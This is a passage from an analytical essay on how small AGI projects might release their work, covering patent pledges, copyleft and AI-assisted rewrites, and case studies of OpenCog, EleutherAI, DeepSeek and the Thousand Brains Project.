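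Numenta has removed this risk for its work on the Thousand Brains Project by promising not to enforce the listed patents. The promise ends for any party that asserts its own patents against Numenta, its affiliates or its licensees, or that profits from someone else doing so. It covers large companies on the same terms. Viviane Clay says the project will keep patenting new findings and adding those patents to the pledge so that it can defend its users.

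A patent pledge can be limited to certain users. The software company DBOS (2026) makes its pledge only to people and organisations that develop, distribute or use free or open-source software. An AGI project could go further and exclude closed products from its pledge. In principle, that would restrict a large company more than the AGPL does, because a patent can cover a method no matter who wrote the code.

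The project would have to pay for patent applications and perhaps for lawsuits against a company with far more lawyers and patents. It would also have to file before publishing, since many countries don't allow patents on ideas that are already public. For a group of ten, a defensive pledge like Numenta's is more realistic.

### Can a company rewrite its way out of copyleft?

Copyleft relies on copyright, which protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it, so a company may study how a system works and write its own version. The traditional safe method is a clean room, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code builds the new program from that specification.

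Hatta argues that copyleft worked partly because rewriting code to avoid its licence was so much work. Rebuilding a system as large as the Linux kernel would have taken skilled engineers years, so it was easier to comply with the licence. AI agents have now made rewriting easy, at least for smaller programs.

The best-known dispute concerns chardet, a Python library that detects which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote the original Python version, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. In March 2026, Blanchard released a version that Anthropic's Claude had rewritten, and changed the licence from the LGPL, a less restrictive relative of the GPL, to the MIT licence. As Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet*, Pilgrim objected that the maintainers knew the old code too well for this to count as a clean-room rewrite, and that using a code generator gave them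 no additional rights.

Blanchard's *chardet rewrite controversy* is an unusually detailed defence of the rewrite. He says that the work took five days and that he told Claude not to use the old code. However, Claude knew much of chardet's design from its training, and its helper agents later read one of the old files in full. He says they did so after Claude had finished the main detection engine. JPlag, a standard program for detecting copied code, found at most 1.3 per cent similarity between the new version and the previous one.

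That figure is weak evidence. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, had agents rewrite six copyleft Python projects with access to the original code. In the first experiment, agents rewrote one project 15 times. The rewriting took a median of 18 minutes and the repairs another 15 minutes, after which every version passed a fixed set of tests.

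In the second experiment, agents rebuilt all six projects from scratch, producing 54 rewrites. Of these, 42 scored below 25 per cent similarity, and 34 of those 42 also passed the tests. Scores varied widely when the same agent repeated the same task. For one project, three runs by Claude scored 48.2, 2.2 and 38.7 per cent. Someone who wants to look independent can therefore run the agent a few times and publish the version with the lowest score.

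These projects had fewer than 10,000 lines of code each, and the tests covered only 20 to 58 per cent of the lines in the originals. A complete AGI system would be harder to rewrite. But agents translated Bun's half a million lines in 11 days, so size alone may not protect a system that has good tests. If a company has to spend an extra month rewriting the code before it can start learning the system, the head start grows by a month and a half when R is 3. Fear of a lawsuit might delay a cautious company for longer.

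It is unclear how justified that fear is. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reported in August that no court had ruled on whether a program counts as independent if the AI system that wrote it was given the original as input. Mandel and colleagues doubt that a clean room can be truly clean if nobody knows what the model saw in training.

In September a US appeals court decided a related case, Doe v. GitHub, in which programmers complained that GitHub's coding assistant reproduced their code without their names and licence terms. The court rejected the claim because, by the programmers' own account, the assistant generated new code and did not strip information from an existing copy, according to National Law Review's *AI Learning or AI Copying*. The ruling concerns only the removal of such information. It does not settle whether training on copyrighted material is lawful or protect AI output from other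 claims, according to Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026).

Even a rich company has had trouble stopping rewrites of its code. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed about 512,000 lines of Claude Code, and AI-made versions appeared within 48 hours. *Vibe Coding* reports that Anthropic's copyright complaints reached the direct copies but not the rewritten ones. A small project would have far less money to spend on enforcing its copyright.

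US copyright requires meaningful human authorship, so if AI agents wrote most of a project's code, the project may not hold the copyright it needs to enforce the AGPL. A team that wants to rely on copyleft should keep records of which code people wrote.

The AGPL is still worth choosing for a project that wants honest companies to share their changes when they launch products. If a project mainly worries about being overtaken, withholding its core, or the records that explain it, will protect it more than any licence.

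### Which release suits which project

| The project's situation | What to release | When | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early work on its own architecture, with no large rival interested | Core, tools, tests and notes | As the work proceeds | MIT for the most users, AGPL to get changes back from products |
| A large company is working on the same design | Tools, and an old version of the core without records of failed experiments | At least a year late | AGPL, with a defensive patent pledge if it holds patents |
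| Fairly standard language models | Weights and tools, with the training recipe only if funders require it | When the model is ready | Permissive |
| Income from selling access | Tools that connect to the system, with the core on its own servers | When customers need them | Permissive for the tools |
| Open AGI matters more than who builds it | Everything, including data and logs, while the system poses little danger | As soon as possible | MIT with a patent pledge |
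| Nearly finished, or capable of serious harm | No code or weights, only a general account of the system's purpose and safety tests | After outside experts have examined the system | No licence to use the system |

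## Judging past releases by their results

OpenCog, DeepSeek and the Thousand Brains Project, discussed earlier for their views on openness, have all published working code. So has EleutherAI, a research group that began as a chat server for volunteers. Their records give some idea of who helped them and who used what they released.

### What would show that a release helped

If a release has worked, outsiders write code that the team merges into its main version and still uses a year later. Other groups reproduce the system's results without the team's help. More outside contributors join the staff than employees leave for a rival. The project catches up with the leaders, or at least falls behind more slowly.

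A rival's use of the code is harder to judge. It shows that strangers can get the code to work, which is encouraging for a project that wants contributors, but it also saves the rival time. If no rival uses the code, it may be too hard to understand, or nobody may want it.

Where possible, a project's distance from the leaders should be measured in months. If the leading system reaches a certain score in January and the project reaches it in October, the project is nine months behind. If it is only six months behind two years later, it has gained ground. This works only when both systems are scored on the same test, as language models usually are. OpenCog and Monty are not, so nobody can say how many months behind they are.

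Even a precise measurement doesn't show what the release caused, because nobody can see how the same project would have done if it had stayed closed. Suppose a project is 12 months behind when it publishes its code and 18 months behind two years later. If it would have been 24 months behind without publishing, the release helped by six months even though the gap grew. But the public record would be the same if the project would otherwise have been only 15 months behind, in which case the release set it back three months.

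When a project switches from closed to open, researchers can at least compare its results before and after. Poolside, a $12 billion company that trains models for programming, may become an example. Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* reports that Poolside recently refocused the whole company on open source and released an open model in April 2026. But companies often change other things at the same time, such as their funding or product, and the rest of the field changes too.

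Well-known releases also give too favourable a picture. People remember the ones that attracted users and forget the many repositories that nobody opened.

### OpenCog: eighteen years in the open

OpenCog is one of the few AGI projects with a closed period to compare with its open one. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel's company Novamente developed a proprietary system that combined logical reasoning, evolutionary learning and other methods around a shared store of knowledge called the Atomspace. In January 2008 the company published large parts of the code as OpenCog, under the AGPL.

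*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) gives the team's own history of the system. While the code was closed, the system produced research papers and a few practical uses, mostly in language processing and signal analysis. After the code was opened, it produced more research and, in Goertzel's words, was used "on the back end of a few practical applications". This account gives no clear sign that opening the code made a large difference to results.

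The release did bring in some valuable work. Linas Vepstas wrote the Pattern Matcher, which at first only searched the Atomspace for patterns but grew into a programming framework and a central part of the system. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source projects, also supported contributors in 2008 and 2009. Nil Geisweiller, who now leads much of the work on reasoning, met Goertzel in 2008, though it is unclear from the history whether the release brought him in.

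Goertzel had hoped for much more. On a web page from around 2016 that collects his writings on open AI, he wrote that OpenCog had "been growing a lot lately". By 2023 he conceded that the project had "pretty much failed" to build a large community. He blamed software that was never easy to use, the lack of simple demonstrations for newcomers, and the unpopularity of AGI until recently. The first two partly reflect work that an open project requires and that OpenCog did not do, or lacked the resources to do. They may also explain why a technically interesting release attracted so few people.

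#### Which companies used it

According to a December 2017 press report on SingularityNET's sale of digital tokens, more than fifty companies were using OpenCog, including Huawei and Cisco. Goertzel founded SingularityNET to run an open marketplace for AI services. The figure may overstate OpenCog's adoption, because the token sale's promoters had a reason to impress people, and "using" could mean anything from a short trial to a finished product.

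In 2019 SingularityNET announced that it was working with Cisco, the maker of networking equipment, according to SiliconANGLE's *SingularityNET and Cisco aim to make humanlike 'artificial general intelligence' real* (2019). SingularityNET's biggest project was a customised version of OpenCog. Cisco could have downloaded the code for free, but it chose to work with the people who wrote it. This somewhat supports the idea that a company wants the inventor along with the invention, although partnerships also bring publicity and technical support, and Cisco was not trying to beat OpenCog to AGI.

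BetaNews' *New collaboration paves the way for Artificial General Intelligence* adds that Hanson Robotics used OpenCog tools in its humanoid robot Sophia. Goertzel was that company's chief scientist, so this is not really outside adoption. Most of the businesses that planned to use OpenCog's successor in 2023 were not really outsiders either. TrueAGI, Zarqa, Rejuve Biotech and Sophiaverse all have ties to SingularityNET.

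#### The rebuild

Around 2020, several developers decided to rewrite OpenCog almost from scratch, as OpenCog Hyperon, because the old version was hard to scale and hard to use. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected the old version to a deep-learning library so that it could combine logic with neural networks, but it ran far more slowly than the networks, especially on graphics chips.

Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and adds a new programming language called MeTTa. MeTTa programs are stored in the Atomspace, so the system can inspect and rewrite its own programs. Hyperon also reverses part of Vepstas's contribution. His Pattern Matcher had gradually taken on more program logic, whereas Hyperon's matcher mainly matches patterns and MeTTa handles the logic.

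Goertzel and colleagues admit that a small group linked to SingularityNET and TrueAGI did most of this work in a "somewhat insular manner". For several years, then, OpenCog resembled a closed project, even though its code was public under an open licence. Goertzel and colleagues planned to release an alpha, or early test version, around the end of March 2024 and then campaign to recruit outside developers.

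The alpha came about twenty months late. IT Brief Australia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025) reported its release in November 2025. The ASI Alliance, which SingularityNET formed with two other companies, claimed in its announcement that the Atomspace and MeTTa were now extremely fast and scalable, but said that speed on denser workloads would come only with later modules. Goertzel acknowledged that there was "still work to be done".

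Hyperon therefore entered 2026 as alpha software at best. The download page for OpenCog's *hyperon 0.2.10* describes the system as "pre-alpha". The developers also have several versions of the Atomspace and at least three programs that run MeTTa, so a newcomer first has to find out which ones to use. Faster software doesn't by itself supply general intelligence, and in 2023 the team wrote that Hyperon lacked many aspects of it that an ordinary one-year-old has.

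#### Could rivals not copy it, or did they not want to?

No leading AI company is known to have built its main system on OpenCog in eighteen years. This does not prove that the code is useless without its authors' tacit knowledge, because no company is publicly known to have made a serious attempt to copy OpenCog and failed.

A simpler explanation for the record is that large companies weren't interested in OpenCog. It never had a result they needed to match, and it worked badly with the neural networks and graphics chips they were spending billions on. Its own developers eventually chose to start again, so a rival that spent 18 months learning the code around, say, 2017 would have mastered a system they were about to replace.

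OpenCog is a poor test of whether publishing code lets a large company overtake a small project, but a better test of whether it attracts help. The result on help is discouraging, because only a few people joined, although they were excellent.

### EleutherAI: volunteers who trained language models

EleutherAI worked in the open almost from the start. It began in July 2020 on the chat service Discord, soon after OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's servers, and EleutherAI's volunteers wanted to build an open equivalent.

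They began with the data, and by the end of 2020 they had assembled and published the Pile, more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. Then they wrote training code and borrowed chips from Google's programme for researchers and from CoreWeave, a cloud company. The volunteers published GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. They released the code and data along with the weights.

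GPT-NeoX builds on code that two large companies had already published, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Without it, the part-time volunteers who wrote GPT-NeoX would probably have needed much longer to learn how to spread a model over dozens of chips. In this case, the small project benefited from large companies' openness before it had anything to offer in return.

#### What the large companies took

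The clearest example is a small change to the transformer. In the usual design, each layer runs attention, which relates the words of a text to one another, and then passes the result to a second network. GPT-J feeds the same input to both parts at once and adds their outputs, so neither has to wait for the other. Google adopted this arrangement in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model described in April 2022, and credited GPT-J's developers. Google reported that the change made large-scale training about 15 per cent faster. In tests, quality fell slightly at 8 billion parameters but not at 62 billion.

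Within ten months, Google had tested the change at several model sizes and used it in a model 27 times as large as GPT-NeoX-20B. The change also seems to have worked best at sizes that the volunteers could not afford. A saving of 15 per cent is worth far more on a run like PaLM's than on GPT-J's. EleutherAI had benefited from Google too, however, as it trained GPT-J on chips that Google lent it for free.

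Meta also took data, training the first LLaMA model partly on a collection of books from the Pile. Smaller organisations got working tools that many of them would otherwise have had to write. Stability AI and Together used the GPT-NeoX code to train their own models, and Hugging Face ran its public ranking of open models with a testing program that EleutherAI maintains.

#### How its position changed

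EleutherAI fell further behind in model size. Its largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3 and a twenty-seventh the size of PaLM, which came out two months after it. In May 2022 Meta made a 175-billion-parameter model available to researchers, so EleutherAI was no longer the main source of large open models. Size is a crude measure, but the volunteers had no advantage in quality that would reverse the result.

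The leading companies pulled away because they had more money and chips throughout, not because they had read EleutherAI's code. Anthropic, whose founders had already trained large models at OpenAI, built its own training infrastructure from scratch in less than a year. Keeping GPT-NeoX private might have delayed some small companies by months, but it would hardly have slowed Google or OpenAI.

The missing comparison matters less here than usual. A closed EleutherAI would have had no volunteers and probably no free chips, so it would hardly have existed. Publication also brought the project a reputation. In 2023 it became a non-profit institute with money from Stability AI, Hugging Face and others, and some of its volunteers became paid staff.

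EleutherAI also lost people. Of its three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black left to start an AI safety company, and Leo Gao went to OpenAI. Its volunteers had learned to train large models by working in public, where any employer could see what they had done.

After 2022 EleutherAI mostly stopped trying to match the largest models. Its 2023 Pythia project trained 16 small models and published 154 saved copies of each, so that researchers could study how a model changes as it learns. This kind of project suits a group with few chips, and nobody else was offering anything like it at the time. EleutherAI did very well at giving researchers open models to study, but it failed to keep up with OpenAI.

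### DeepSeek: publishing the machinery

DeepSeek is far better funded than the other cases, so its success would not show that ten people could do the same. But it published code, and large companies responded within weeks, so it is useful for estimating how long they take to absorb a release.

DeepSeek released much of the software it used to train and run its models in the last week of February 2025, a month after its reasoning model R1 made the company famous. Many of the parts are for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. This saves computation, but the experts are on different chips, so the chips have to exchange a lot of data.

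| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Speeds up multi-head latent attention while a model writes its answer |
| DeepEP | Moves data quickly between chips that hold different experts |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices using compact eight-bit numbers |
| DualPipe | Schedules training so that chips calculate while they send data |
| EPLB | Copies the busiest experts and spreads the work evenly |
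| 3FS | Lets many machines read training data at high speed |

A group with eight chips has little use for most of what DeepSeek released. DeepSeek tuned its code for Nvidia's Hopper chips and reported that one unit of its system for generating answers spreads the model's experts over 144 chips. The release was open to everybody, but it was most valuable to organisations with large Hopper clusters.

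#### How quickly outsiders used it

The developers of SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, built several of the components into their software. In early May 2025, a little over two months after the release, the SGLang team reported that it had run DeepSeek's model on 96 chips at nearly the speed DeepSeek had reported.

Tencent, a large Chinese technology company that also trains its own language models, went further. In April 2025 DeepSeek merged changes from Tencent's networking engineers that made DeepEP up to 30 per cent faster. The engineers had taken about eight weeks to improve on one part of the system. Tencent shared the changes even though the permissive licence did not require it to.

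This is the closest these cases come to a measured absorption time, and it is very short. It concerns a single component that can be scored clearly by its speed, and Tencent's engineers were already experts in that kind of work. An absorption time of 18 months is still plausible for an entire unfamiliar architecture, but it looks much too long for well-made tools in a field where every large company already works.

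DeepSeek also got help from a rival, which under the head-start model might make up for some of the loss. Both companies now had a faster DeepEP and similar uses for it, so the improvement did little to change the gap between them, though it may have helped both against companies that did not use the code.

#### What DeepSeek kept back

DeepSeek explained in April 2025 why it was not publishing the complete program that serves its models to users. It had built the program on an old version of vLLM and changed it heavily, the program depended on other internal tools, and its small team could not maintain a public version. DeepSeek said it would instead contribute separate pieces to existing open projects. If the work of tidying and supporting the code deterred DeepSeek, a group of ten has good reason to take that work seriously.

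The method for training R1 was a larger gap. DeepSeek had published the weights and a paper in January 2025, but neither the training code nor the data. Eight days later Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public effort to rebuild what was missing. It planned three steps:

1. Have R1 write out solutions to problems, and train a smaller model on them.
2. Rebuild the reinforcement learning that had taught DeepSeek's model to reason.
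3. Repeat the whole sequence, from an ordinary language model to a finished reasoning model.

Hugging Face announced that it had finished the first step in late May, after four months. It had collected 350,000 checked solutions and trained a model with 7 billion parameters that matched DeepSeek's own small version. Because this step depended on having R1 to copy from, it did not show how to make R1.

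ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made faster progress on the second step. In March 2025 its researchers and colleagues at Tsinghua University published a method called DAPO. They had first applied the algorithm in DeepSeek's paper to a model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 30 points on a set of competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same base model, and the researchers suspected that its paper left out important details. They made four changes of their own, reached 50 points with half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and published their code and data.

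ByteDance initially scored 17 points lower because details were missing from DeepSeek's R1 release. It made up the loss within about two months of the release, so the omissions did not protect DeepSeek for long. Open-R1, a community project that also tried to fill gaps in the release, had a different task and fewer resources. The speeds of the two efforts therefore cannot be compared exactly, but ByteDance was ahead on the harder part.

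#### Where DeepSeek stands in 2026

It is hard to argue that openness ruined DeepSeek, which is valued at roughly US$52 billion. It is also hard to credit openness for that valuation, because R1 was cheap and impressive, and people might have paid for it even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private.

DeepSeek's lead among open developers seems less secure than its finances. Newcomer dates the loss of American ground in open models to DeepSeek's breakout in 2025, but its examples of models that start-ups now build on by default are Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Moonshot followed DeepSeek's published design closely when it built Kimi K2 in 2025, with changes such as more experts. A rival thus won users with a design that DeepSeek had worked out. Moonshot used the papers and weights, though, so the infrastructure code was probably not decisive.

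DeepSeek's distance from the closed leaders may not have changed much. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI first showed o1, and open-weight models as a group still trail by about four months. The group figure is an average that includes DeepSeek's competitors, so DeepSeek's own lag could be shorter or longer. Even if that lag were known, nobody could separate the effect of six pieces of infrastructure code from the effects of its models, its papers and the chips it could obtain.

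### The Thousand Brains Project: too early to tell

The Thousand Brains Project published its code in November 2024, so it has had less than two years to attract outsiders. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Viviane Clay gives mostly safety and fairness reasons for open-sourcing, but she also values early feedback from academia, industry and the community, and hopes that more safety researchers and specialists will join as the system improves. She argues that Monty, the project's system, is easy to inspect because people can see how it reaches a conclusion. That should also help a newcomer find out why it made a mistake.

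The discussion gives no numbers for outside code, reproductions or recruits, but it shows the kind of person the project attracts. One member had spent decades distributing free software, and another had founded a large open-source game modification. Such people know a lot about running open projects, and Monty will need that knowledge if it grows. But their experience doesn't show whether they have improved the learning system.

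Numenta, the company where the project began, had already published NuPIC, software based on its earlier theory of the brain, in 2013. NuPIC attracted a loyal community, and when Numenta stopped developing it, some of these people continued with their own version. Publishing NuPIC did not make Numenta a leader in AI. No large company used it to overtake Numenta either, most likely because, as with OpenCog, large companies saw nothing in it that they needed.

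The forum's main critic, a member called ash, has heard such promises about earlier open technologies. Ash says they ended up being used only by those with the most resources, gave criminals new methods, or deprived people of careers they had spent years training for.

Hobbyists run language models at home, and small firms train models with EleutherAI's code, so it is not literally true that only the richest adopt open technology. It is much more plausible that the richest gain the most from it. Google could use GPT-J's design in a model that the design's inventors could not have afforded, and DeepSeek's tools are far more valuable to a company with a large cluster. If Monty ever controls robots well, a company with factories will similarly gain more from it than a small project will.

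Ash also suggests a way to use publication against large companies. A project could build models for sensitive fields, prove that they work and publish the results, but release the models themselves only if someone else began profiting from a similar system. Companies might then not invest, because a free competitor could appear at any time. The idea is ingenious, but a rich company could learn from the published results which systems are worth pursuing, and it may expect to earn its money back before the free version catches up. Ash concedes that the plan would also make powerful enemies.

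One member, ash, argued that even if an open community restrains itself, competition outside it rewards whoever drops their scruples first. Another member replied that well-meaning people greatly outnumber bad ones, so the community could grow into a counterweight. Neither persuaded the other. But ash did not want to change the project's course and was still thinking about what to contribute, so a project can apparently attract help even from people who expect its rivals to benefit.

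There is little evidence yet about whom Monty's release has helped. Clay says Monty's abilities are nowhere near replacing anyone's job. No rival is known to have built on it, and none has had much reason to try.

### The four cases side by side

"Unknown" in the table means that no reliable count or test is available, not that the answer is zero.

| Sign | OpenCog | EleutherAI | DeepSeek's infrastructure code | Thousand Brains Project |
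|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside code merged | Some, including the Pattern Matcher, but no large community | Volunteers wrote most of the code | Some, including Tencent's changes to DeepEP | Unknown |
| Independent reproduction | Unknown | Other groups trained models with its code | SGLang nearly matched the reported speed | Unknown |
| Recruits | A few strong developers, though the role of the release is unclear | Volunteers became staff, and one founder left for OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
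| Rivals' use | None known among leading AI companies | Google used a design, Meta used data | Tencent used and improved it | None known |
| Distance from the leaders | No common test | Grew, measured by model size | Perhaps little changed, with the effect of the release unknown | No common test |
| Likely result if kept closed | Perhaps similar, judging by the years before 2008 | The project would hardly have existed | Unknown | Unknown |
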